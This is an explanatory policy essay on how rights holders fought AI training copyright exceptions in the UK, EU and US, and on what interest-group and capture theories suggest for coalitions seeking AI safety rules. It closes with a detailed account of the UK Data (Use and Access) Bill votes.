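# What the creative industries' fight against AI copyright exceptions shows about coalitions for AI safety rules

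## What was the fight about, and who was on each side?

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from billions of pieces of text, pictures and sound, much of it copyrighted. Between 2022 and 2026, musicians, authors, publishers, film studios and news organisations fought legal changes that would have let AI developers copy this material for training without permission. The UK government gave up its plan for such a rule in March 2026. The EU already had one and kept it, and the US has mostly left the question to the courts. People who want governments to regulate dangerous AI systems have reason to study this fight because they are trying to constrain many of the same companies.

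The campaigners were mostly rights holders, meaning people or companies that own copyright or a related right. They can include novelists, publishers, record labels, studios and collecting societies, which gather royalties for their members.

### Why training involves copying

A copyright owner can permit or forbid others to copy a work, distribute copies, perform it in public or put it online. The owner usually grants permission through a licence, which sets the terms and often a price. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so a second journalist may report everything the first one found out, as long as the wording is new. That example comes from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed a public consultation and describes in some detail what each side wanted.

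Preparing to train a model involves copying, which can put developers on the wrong side of this line even though they want the model to learn patterns and have little use for stored books. A developer first needs a dataset, and often builds one with a web crawler, a program that visits page after page and saves what it finds. Or the developer downloads a collection that somebody else has assembled, such as the Pile, which included a set of pirated books called Books3. Downloading makes a copy, and cleaning the text and cutting it into word fragments may produce more. Training begins after these steps. The model predicts the next word of a sentence, and software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, according to how far off the prediction was.

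A separate dispute is whether the finished model still contains the works it was trained on. Google told the UK consultation that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. The Publishers Association pointed to a model that had reproduced passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found no evidence that Stability AI's image generator contained any of the works at issue. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

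Developers want an exception however that question is decided, because the copies they make beforehand can themselves infringe copyright. Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took a similar view of EU law in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He wrote that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, though he considered the point hypothetical in the case before him.

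Whether copying infringes copyright depends on the law of the country where the copying happens. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, so an American developer may copy a British novel under American rules whatever Parliament decides.

### One novel under four rules

Suppose a novelist publishes a book. The publisher sells the e-book and posts three chapters free on its website, and someone uploads the whole text to a pirate library. An AI developer wants to train a model on the book.

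If the law requires a licence for every use, the developer has to ask for permission and may be refused. Otherwise, the two sides agree a fee and conditions. Existing UK law is close to this, with one narrow exception. Since 2014, a researcher who may lawfully read the novel may also run software over it for non-commercial research. *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), the Intellectual Property Office's public guidance, defines such text and data mining as automated analysis of text and data for patterns, trends and other useful information. A literary scholar can map the novel's vocabulary under this rule, but a company cannot rely on it to build a commercial chatbot.

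A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy protected works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. The EU has had a general exception since 2019, which applies unless the rights holder opts out by expressly reserving the work, in machine-readable form if the work is online. The UK government proposed much the same in December 2024. Under this arrangement, a developer may copy free chapters of a book if the rights holder hasn't opted out, but not a pirated copy, because the exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access. It is less clear whether a developer may mine an e-book it has bought. Rights holders argued that paying for a work for one purpose, such as listening to music, should not carry a right to mine it.

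Suppose the publisher now opts out by adding an instruction to robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not visit on a site. This protects the chapters on the publisher's own site, but it doesn't protect an extract on a bookseller's page unless the law applies the reservation to the work wherever it appears, as rights holders wanted. Developers wanted signals that a crawler can read where and when it copies the work, and OpenAI complained that later reservations would force a legal review before each new training run.

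The rule's effect depends on how easy it is to opt out. If it is easy and most owners do it, developers will have to buy licences again. If it is hard, developers can in practice use the novel without paying, especially if its author has no publisher to handle the paperwork. The UK Government conceded that it could not forecast which would happen. The scope of the exception is also uncertain in the EU. Advocate General Szpunar urged the Court of Justice not to answer the questions on training in *Like Company*, and two more cases on generative AI are pending there, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

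Without an opt-out, the publisher's reservation has no legal force, so neither author nor publisher can refuse or charge for mining of the free chapters. They can still take the chapters down, put them behind a paywall or block crawlers. Singapore comes closest to this model, and its exception also covers infringing copies if whoever mines them did not know they were infringing. Japan is often grouped with Singapore, but its exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The broadest exception the UK considered would still have covered only copying for analysis. If the chatbot later reproduced a chapter for a user, ordinary copyright law would apply to the output.

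Fair use, the American doctrine, gives no answer in advance. The developer copies the novel, the rights holder sues, and a court weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative";
- the nature of the work, for instance how creative it is;
- how much of the work the defendant took;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

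The second and third factors seem to favor the novelist, since a novel is highly creative and the developer has probably copied all of it. The dispute is mainly about the other two. Technology companies say that training transforms works into something new, and copyright owners say that the results compete with them for income, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The developer lost in that September ruling, the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. But the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling doesn't settle the novelist's case.

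### Why rights holders want disclosure

A right to refuse or to charge is of little use to authors who cannot find out whether a developer used their books. Developers disclose little about their sources. An author can ask a chatbot to recite a book's first chapter, but a model that fails may still have trained on the book without memorising it. A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose its records, but few individuals can afford one. To learn whom to sue or bill, rights holders therefore demanded a training-data transparency duty, which would legally require AI developers to disclose which works or sources they trained on.

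Over 90% of those who answered the question in the UK consultation agreed that developers should disclose their sources. The dispute is about how much detail they should give. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training material that names the main public datasets and describes the crawlers used, without listing individual works. California has required a high-level summary of datasets since January 2026. Our novelist might learn from such a summary that a developer had used a collection known to contain pirated books, which would be a useful lead. The summary probably would not show whether a crawler had picked up the free chapters.

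Rights holders therefore asked for more. The News Media Association, which represents UK news publishers, wanted file names and digital identifiers. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to the UK Parliament, which passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, called for enough detail to let creators identify their work and negotiate licences. Developers replied that a single item may contain several works with different owners, that no reliable register matches works to owners, and that the lists would expose trade secrets. Start-ups said they could not afford the manual checking. Some respondents suggested, as a compromise, that developers publish an outline of their sources and give a fuller answer to any rights holder who asks about a specific work. The UK has no such duty so far.

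### Who wanted what

The UK consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of the respondents, 81% wanted to require a licence for every use, 10% wanted no change and 3% backed the government's preferred option, an exception with an opt-out. The exception without an opt-out had the least support. Most responses came from the creative side, and many repeated template letters from campaigning organisations, so these percentages are good evidence of who mobilised but not of what the public thinks.

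The two sides were also unequal in economic size. Glenster, Hampton and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*, put the contribution of the UK's creative industries at about £124.6 billion and that of its AI companies at £3.7 billion. These figures overstate the gap because the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, and the AI figure leaves out firms that merely use AI.

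The rights holders' side included Sony Music and other music companies, the Publishers Association, the Hollywood studios' Motion Picture Association, newspaper groups, and bodies for individual creators such as the Society of Authors. The American side was similar. The Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* describes one coalition, the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include both the record labels' trade body and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Rights holders also had political support. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026).

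These groups agreed that developers must ask permission first. They agree less on what should happen once developers do ask, because licensing money may not reach everyone. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had brought anything to individual creators. Independent record labels reported that very few smaller AI developers had approached them, although 39% of the Independent Publishers' Guild's members had already licensed content or were in talks. Open Future, which campaigns for the digital commons, argues in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that licensing happens mainly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. Performers and film workers also want things that copyright does not provide, such as job protection and limits on deepfakes. The *Financial Times* told the government that AI innovation and copyright were compatible, but many other respondents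 were hostile to AI altogether.

Developers were divided too. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition asked the UK for an exception without an opt-out, and the Startup Coalition argued that anything narrower would favour the largest companies. Google backed a modified opt-out, and some members of the trade body techUK called the government's plan the "minimum bar necessary". Several model developers opposed the plan because they expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would achieve little, which was nearly the opposite of what rights holders feared. Many developers praised fair use as permissive, while some rights holders said they preferred it to the EU's system because they expected courts to read it narrowly.

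In Europe, the technology industry's dispute is over how opt-outs should work. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post for the industry's Disruptive Competition Project, warned the European Commission against mandating costly and ineffective opt-out mechanisms. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, called the EU's arrangement balanced but added that describing it this way hides a trade-off, since easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. Open Future, which has different politics, agrees with that diagnosis but concludes that developers should make a collective payment to creators. The French developer Mistral has also called for a levy.

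Libraries, researchers and digital-rights groups only partly belong on the developers' side, where they are often placed. Most of them want room for research. The UK's Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked for a wider research exception. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a broad research exception for the whole EU, along with an agreed opt-out standard and a registry that rights holders could use. Academics were also split. Glenster and colleagues recommended mandatory disclosure and urged the government not to adopt any TDM exception before a robust economic analysis.

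### How safety rules differ

Safety-oriented regulation means rules that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These rules may require developers to report serious incidents, undergo outside testing and audits, or publish a safety framework that explains how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any.

Copyright protects an identifiable owner, who can license the use for a fee, and the use then no longer wrongs them. Nobody can sell such consent on behalf of everyone a dangerous system might injure. A developer could license every book in its dataset and still release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' computers. Conversely, an app that identifies mushrooms from scraped photographs might infringe thousands of copyrights and endanger hardly anyone. Szpunar made the general point that intellectual property law can deal with only a small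 fraction of AI's consequences.

Copyright rules and AI safety rules overlap. The AI Act's copyright summary is one of many duties the statute places on AI companies, and some supporters of disclosure in the UK hoped it would also reveal biases in models. But the two can conflict. Anthropic used safety as an argument against the rights holders when it told the UK government that an exception without an opt-out would "improve AI safety".

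### The position in late 2026

After the UK government retreated, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister in October that it had yet to say what regulatory action it intended (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The European Commission opened a new consultation in September (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

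| | Proposal | What rights holders sought | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | TDM exception with opt-out | A licence for every use and a transparency duty | Plan dropped in March; no new law |
| EU | TDM exception with opt-out, in law since 2019 | Stronger protection against unlicensed training | Exception still in force; Commission consulting on changes |
| US | Training without a licence, through fair use or a new statute | Licences and payment, with no new exception | Courts still deciding fair use case by case |

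## What do theories of interest groups and capture predict?

The campaign against AI training exceptions was more successful in some places than in others. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why such campaigns succeed or fail. Their theories disagree, so the results of the copyright campaign can be evidence against some of them. The theories that fit those results should be more useful to people who want AI safety rules.

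### Who finds it worthwhile to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational. A political win usually benefits the whole group, including members who did nothing for it. If one record label pays for the campaign that defeats a training exception, its competitors keep their rights too, so each label would rather let another one pay. This collective action problem tends to keep people who share an interest from organising.

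Olson put the point as a condition. Call the value of the win to the whole group V, one member's share of it F, and the cost of the campaign C. The member will pay for everything alone if F × V is greater than C. This version treats the win as something money can reliably buy. Lobbying is less certain than that, so it helps to add p, the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of success:

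F × V × p > C

As a made-up example, suppose a copyright exception for AI training would cost the music industry £100m, and a £1m campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points. A label that would bear 20% of that loss can expect to gain 0.2 × £100m × 0.1, or £2m, from the campaign. That is more than the campaign costs, so the label would benefit even if it paid for the whole campaign itself.

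A rule that brought 60 million citizens £10bn in total would be worth a hundred times the music industry's stake, but only about £167 to each citizen. If a £1m campaign raised the chance of getting the rule by 10 percentage points, its expected return would be £1bn for the public as a whole and about £17 for each citizen. No citizen would spend £1m to gain £17. Citizens might not even give £10 each, because a £10 donation pays for one hundred-thousandth of the campaign and, if its effect is in proportion, brings the donor an expected return of about a sixtieth of a penny.

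Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying the whole cost, as the label would. The citizens are a "latent" group, in which no one person's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. Many real groups fall in between. If the music industry had twenty labels with 5% each, every label would expect £500,000, so none would pay the whole cost alone, but three of them could split it and make a profit. Olson thought that theory could not settle whether they would manage to agree. Agreement is more likely in a small group because each label can see whether the others are paying.

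Even a privileged group tends to do too little. Suppose a second £1m would raise the chance of success by another 4 points. The industry would gain £4m, but the big label would get only £0.8m of that, so it stops after the first million. It has also paid the whole £1m while getting a fifth of the benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Latent groups need coercion or a selective incentive, a benefit that an organisation gives only to its members. For example, writers might join an association because it checks members' contracts, and their subscriptions would also pay for lobbying. Olson regarded this lobbying as a by-product of what large organisations do for their members. Established organisations have a further advantage because they have already found members, hired staff and agreed who pays what, all of which a new campaign has to do before it wins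 anything.

Safety advocates seem to be in the same position as the 60 million citizens. But I would not rely heavily on the comparison, because Olson assumed self-interest and admitted that the theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic groups.

A donor who cares about everybody's benefit counts the full £10bn instead of £167, so the £1m campaign is worth £1bn to them. A few rich altruists could therefore do for the public what a dominant label does for its industry. But they would have money without many members, and politicians also want votes.

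### What politicians get in return

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry may want it to use that power to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), or fix prices. Because subsidies attract newcomers who claim a share, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. In return, the industry gives a political party the votes and resources it needs.

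Voters rarely stop industries from winning these favours, because they choose representatives only every few years and on many issues at once. An oil import quota costs each voter too little to justify the effort of learning about it. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the people who would have paid for those favours never notice.

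The article's evidence is mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states with more trucks on farms, longer rail hauls and better roads. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The finding about roads fits a public-interest explanation equally well, since heavy trucks damage bad roads. A second test, of when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler called "not robust".

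His account of opposition matters more for copyright. Licensing barbers costs each customer very little, so customers don't fight it. When the people who would pay are themselves organised, they can "weaken, delay, or prevent" the law. Veterinarians had one well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock per rural resident licensed vets later. The AI copyright dispute is a much larger case of organised opposition, since one organised industry is asking for a rule at another's expense.

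Dickinson (2026) draws on Olson and Stigler in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue that the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. That argument is strongest where no other organised industry stands to lose.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why even a powerful industry seldom gets everything it wants. In Peltzman's model, a politician's support rises with the industry's profits and falls with the prices consumers pay. The politician lets the price rise until a further small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from the industry. The price usually ends up between the competitive level and the one a monopolist would choose.

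Peltzman was later less critical of safety rules than Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may do good on balance and still favor big firms over small ones. American drug approval requires expensive trials that established companies can more easily afford, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Compulsory testing and audits of AI systems could likewise reduce risk while protecting the largest developers from competition. Peltzman did not treat such a side effect as proof that a rule is a sham. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket similarly criticizes Stigler's most famous line as an overclaim.

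### Where the costs and benefits fall

Organised industries do not always block laws that burden them for the public's sake. Congress passed a demanding Clean Air Act in 1970, for example. Melnick sets out why lawmakers would have been expected to neglect citizens on this issue: each citizen gains only a little from clean air, while a small number of companies bear most of the cost.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for such cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He distinguished concentrated interests, where each of a few parties has a large stake, from diffuse ones, where each of many has a small stake. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, lists the four kinds of politics that result.

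| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Stigler mostly had client politics in mind, where an industry benefits and the public barely notices the cost. A training exception falls mainly under interest group politics, since developers gain and rights holders lose. Most safety rules fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers bear the cost and everybody else gets a somewhat lower risk of disaster. Such a rule faces organised opponents while its beneficiaries are unorganised, so it needs a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause and rouses the public. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

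The scheme has a serious gap, as the legal scholar Peter Schuck pointed out and DeLong repeats, because often nobody knows who will gain or lose. The UK's proposed opt-out was one such case, and the harm from advanced AI is even harder to forecast. People may also misjudge their own position. For example, an author who expects large licensing fees might campaign hard for a right that turns out to be worth very little.

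*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, keeps Wilson's four categories but sorts issues by which side has organised, because politics helps determine where costs and benefits fall. The chapter contrasts the National Rifle Association, which can reward and punish politicians, with the future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI accident have the same problem. But on this version of the theory, advocates can change the kind of politics they face by organising a neglected group or by redesigning a proposal so that an organised group gains from it.

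Wilson also thought that ideas and officials' own fears mattered. DeLong notes that a drug regulator's worst fear is approving another thalidomide, and that regulators get less blame when patients die waiting for a useful drug. An AI safety agency might well become cautious for the same reason, even if the industry pressed it to relax its rules.

### Moral arguments and money together

When Bruce Yandle reviewed regulations for the US government, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to get rid of costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) begins with this puzzle.

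Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close. In a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition, one partner makes the moral case for a rule and the other profits from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both. The Baptists give politicians reasons they can use in public, and the bootleggers help pay for the politics. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

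Such partners agree on a rule but not on its purpose, so its details matter a lot. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, but they would oppose an effective ban on Sunday drinking. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because power stations now had less reason to buy low-sulphur coal from the West.

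It is too easy to see examples of this theory everywhere. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser profited when the government restricted logging on federal land to protect the spotted owl. Timber prices rose, and the company's quarterly earnings went up by 81%. This shows that Weyerhaeuser gained from the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the company helped bring them about.

Novelists and musicians can make the moral case against unlicensed training, while labels and publishers stand to gain much of the licensing income. The roles overlap, since novelists also want to be paid and a publisher may believe that copying without permission is wrong. In a coalition for safety rules, the bootlegger could be a rights holder who wants disclosure in order to sue, or an AI company that expects the rules to hurt its rivals.

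### When money fails

E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The onlookers outnumber the fighters, so the result depends on how many of them join in and on whose side. The losing side therefore has a reason to draw more people in, while the winning side wants to keep the fight private. Weaker groups can use this strategy without matching their opponents' spending, but it is risky because newcomers bring their own concerns and may change what the fight is about.

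In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted while the subject stayed technical and voters ignored it. Politicians needed the managers' expertise and lost nothing by deferring to them. When voters follow an issue closely, as they have with executive pay, politicians can lose votes by deferring to business, and business loses much of its advantage.

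Scandals can make a quiet issue noisy. In a later book, *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee found that scandals can often mobilise the public against big business. But public anger does not reliably produce new policy, especially in the United States, as the Niskanen Center notes when introducing an interview with them, *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*.

Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors examined the effect of money in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They sampled Washington lobbyists, giving more weight to the more active ones, and asked what each had most recently worked on. This produced 98 issues, most of them obscure. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially.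 A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won.

The status quo has an advantage because a proposal must survive every veto point, a stage in lawmaking at which somebody can stop or delay it, while its opponents need to succeed at only one. Opponents can also raise doubts about what the change would do, which is easier than proving that it would work. Money can still matter. The authors argued that existing policy already reflects earlier contests that rich interests won, and that wealthy groups often appear on both sides of the same issue.

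The study covers the US Congress, which has an unusually large number of veto points. A British government with a secure majority faces fewer obstacles, so the status quo should have less of an advantage in the UK. Who benefits from the status quo also varies. Existing law favours rights holders more in Britain than in the EU, where the exception is already in force. On safety, a lack of binding rules favours developers, so they benefit from delay. Once a US state has passed a safety law, the law's supporters are the ones defending the status quo.

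### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated or organised interest steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People often use the term more loosely, to mean that the wrong side won. The idea is closely associated with Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The interest need not be a business, so the concept can apply to authors as well as record labels. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), Wilson reasoned that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will try to capture the National Science Foundation.

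Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should:

- define the public interest in a way that others could challenge with evidence;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest concerned;
- show that this interest intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

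Suppose a government drafts a rule requiring AI developers to disclose itemised lists of the works they trained on, meets developers several times, and then requires only a one-page summary. Someone alleging capture might define the public interest as letting authors find out, at reasonable cost, whether a developer used their books. The summary serves that aim less well and suits developers better, so the first two conditions appear to be met. The third remains uncertain. If officials dropped the lists because no reliable register matches works to owners, they may have made the same decision without any lobbying. Minutes, drafts and letters would help show whether lobbying changed the decision.

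The first condition is likely to be the hardest to meet in copyright, because people disagree about how to weigh creators' income against cheaper access to data. Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with different regulators, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. A safety law that large developers had diluted could easily be a case of weak capture and still be worth keeping.

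Carpenter argues that a rule matching a company's wishes is not enough to show capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites this point in a study of 2,664 comments to US agencies. The study found little sign that comments alone let businesses overwhelm regulators with information.

### Six predictions

These theories imply the following about copyright and AI safety. Each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

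1. Established organisations will run the copyright campaigns, and a few large ones will pay most of the bill. Individual creators will take part mainly through bodies that already provide them with services. Safety campaigns will depend on a small number of big donors. A lasting campaign that lived on small gifts from previously unorganised people would be hard to square with Olson.

2. Developers will get less of what they want on copyright than on safety, because another organised industry opposes them on copyright. Where strong safety rules do pass, a scandal, a political entrepreneur or an organised ally should have helped. If such rules pass regularly without any of these, Wilson's scheme is missing something important.

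3. The side defending existing law will usually win, whichever side is richer. Rights holders should find it easier to block an exception in the UK than to remove one in the EU, and they should struggle to obtain new transparency duties anywhere. Safety advocates should do better at resisting preemption, a federal law or order that prevents US states from making or enforcing their own rules, than at passing new statutes.

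4. Rights holders and safety advocates will both do better when the public is paying attention than when officials and companies are settling technical details. Their gains should follow press coverage and shrink during implementation. A major concession won before the public had noticed the issue would count against this.

5. Coalitions will hold together on rules that earn money for the richer partner and weaken on everything else. Labels and publishers should work hardest for rules that lead to paid licences, and much less for job protection or limits on dangerous AI. Heavy spending by them on safety measures with no commercial value would be evidence against Yandle.

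6. Large AI developers will be readiest to accept safety rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals, and will resist rules that bind only the largest firms. Lawmakers will weaken what advocates propose without giving developers everything they ask for. Even if this happens, calling it capture would require evidence that the developers' own efforts moved policy away from a stated public interest.

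## How did rights holders get the UK government to drop its plan?

The British government has twice proposed a broad copyright exception for text and data mining, and dropped it both times. It first did so in June 2022, when the Intellectual Property Office announced that anyone would be able to mine copyright works for any purpose, including commercial ones. The office had consulted on several options and picked the most permissive. Rights holders could not have opted out or forbidden mining by contract. Developers would still have needed lawful access to the works, so publishers could have charged them for a subscription, but not extra for mining.

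Trade bodies for music and publishing lobbied against the plan. In January 2023 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to pause it, and in February the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not go ahead with it. Ministers had not published a bill, so Parliament never voted on the exception.

This quick win doesn't fit well with the prediction that rights holders do best when the public is paying attention. ChatGPT was two months old, and hardly anyone outside the affected industries had heard of text and data mining. A better explanation is that the campaigners were defending existing law, so they only had to persuade ministers not to change it.

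Stopping the exception didn't get anybody paid. The Intellectual Property Office asked the two sides to write a voluntary code of practice, but in February 2024 the government admitted that they could not agree on one. Labour took over the problem when it won the general election that July. It had told the creative industries that it would "support, maintain and promote the UK's strong copyright regime", a promise that later embarrassed it in parliamentary debates (Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament).

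### A consultation with a stated preference

The new government opened its own consultation on 17 December 2024 and gave people ten weeks to answer. It set out four options:

- option 0, leave the law as it was;
- option 1, require a licence in all cases;
- option 2, create a broad exception with no opt-out;
- option 3, create an exception with an opt-out, together with transparency measures.

Ministers said they preferred option 3. It was milder than the 2022 plan, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, seems to have seen it as a compromise. The following May, he told MPs that he had thought an opt-out might bring the two sides together but now accepted that it would not, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He also regretted stating a preference, because it looked as if he had taken a side before hearing everyone.

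Lord Knight, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the sector's trust in the government had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option", and that the sector no longer believed ministers' reassurances (Parallel Parliament has the speech). The government's preference also helped the campaign by giving creators a single option to oppose. Four open options would have given them plenty to disagree about among themselves.

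### The campaign outside Parliament

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched on 16 December, the day before the consultation opened. Its members included the record labels' trade body, the Society of Authors, the Motion Picture Association, Getty Images and several newspaper groups. All had existed for years and already had staff and members, as one would expect from Olson's theory.

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers ran the same cover with the slogan "Make It Fair". They told readers that the government wanted to let technology companies use British creative work without permission or payment. The campaign did not have to buy the space because its members owned the newspapers. On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album of recordings made in empty studios. They used the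 track titles, read in order, to accuse the government of legalising music theft.

Campaigners also gave their supporters letters and survey answers to copy. The UK Government received 10,110 of the 11,520 responses through its online form and the rest by email. Of those who answered online, 88% chose licensing in all cases and 3% chose the government's option. The 81% for licensing given earlier comes from the final report, and probably differs because of how officials counted the emails.

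Template responses are weak evidence of public opinion, but the organisations behind them had shown that they could get thousands of people to act within ten weeks, which a politician might reasonably care about. The volume of responses also led ministers to argue for months afterwards that they could not legislate on transparency until they had finished reading them, a delay the campaign can hardly have wanted.

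### How a data bill became a copyright bill

The consultation did not involve a vote that rights holders could win. They needed a bill for that, and the government happened to have one in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, where it has no majority. The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and coroners' access to data, among other things, but had no clause on AI or copyright.

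Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have required developers to be transparent about their training data, but would not have outlawed the opt-out. She argued that UK law already required developers to get permission, but that owners could not enforce this without knowing who had copied what. "What you cannot see, you cannot enforce", she told peers on 19 May 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)).

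Rights holders defeated the government's preferred option, the opt-out, although it never came before Parliament. The well-known Lords votes were on a separate duty, which peers backed repeatedly but which did not become law.

The first vote, on 28 January 2025, was formally about what the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, should put in an annual report. In effect, it was a vote on a package that would have made web crawlers and AI developers comply with UK copyright law and disclose what they copied, with the Commissioner enforcing it. The Lords agreed by 145 votes to 126, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the official voting record. Only 22 Conservatives voted for it, but it would have lost by three without them. Most other Conservatives appear to have abstained deliberately, since UK Parliament lists 116 Conservatives voting for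 a different amendment on the same day.

By 19 May the Conservatives had changed their minds. According to the UK Parliament record, 123 of them voted in favour that day, along with 67 crossbenchers (peers without a party), 58 Liberal Democrats and 18 Labour rebels. No Conservative voted with the government. Kidron would now have won without Conservative votes, but their support meant the official opposition in the Commons was also on her side.

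Some of her supporters had a personal stake and declared it, as the rules require. Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats, chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. Lord Berkeley was a composer, and Lord Freyberg belonged to a collecting society for artists. They could explain from experience, without needing a briefing, how small royalties work.

### Ping-pong and financial privilege

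The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed Kidron's January clauses. The two Houses then had to settle their differences by "ping-pong". The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* explains that both Houses must agree on a bill's wording before it can become law, so they send it back and forth and respond to each other's changes. Each time the Lords voted for transparency, the Commons could vote it out again.

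The Commons could also reject Lords amendments on procedural grounds. It claims sole authority over taxes and public spending, which it calls its financial privilege, so it can reject a Lords amendment solely because it would cost public money. The Lords are then expected to give up that version, although they may propose a different one.

Press reports that described this as the government's trick were partly right, as was Complete Music Update's *Data Bill ping pong continues* (2025), which described ministers as "invoking" the privilege. Ministers have no say in which amendments qualify, according to UK Parliament's procedural note *Financial privilege*, but the Commons can waive its privilege by agreeing to the amendment. On 22 May the Deputy Speaker told MPs that she would record a waiver if they did so. The government asked them to vote the amendment down, and they did.

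Financial privilege made Kidron's drafting much harder, because a transparency duty is weak without a regulator and a regulator costs money. Her 19 May version, Amendment 49D, therefore let ministers decide whether to provide for enforcement. The Deputy Speaker still ruled that it engaged financial privilege, and Kyle then complained that it contained no enforcement powers.

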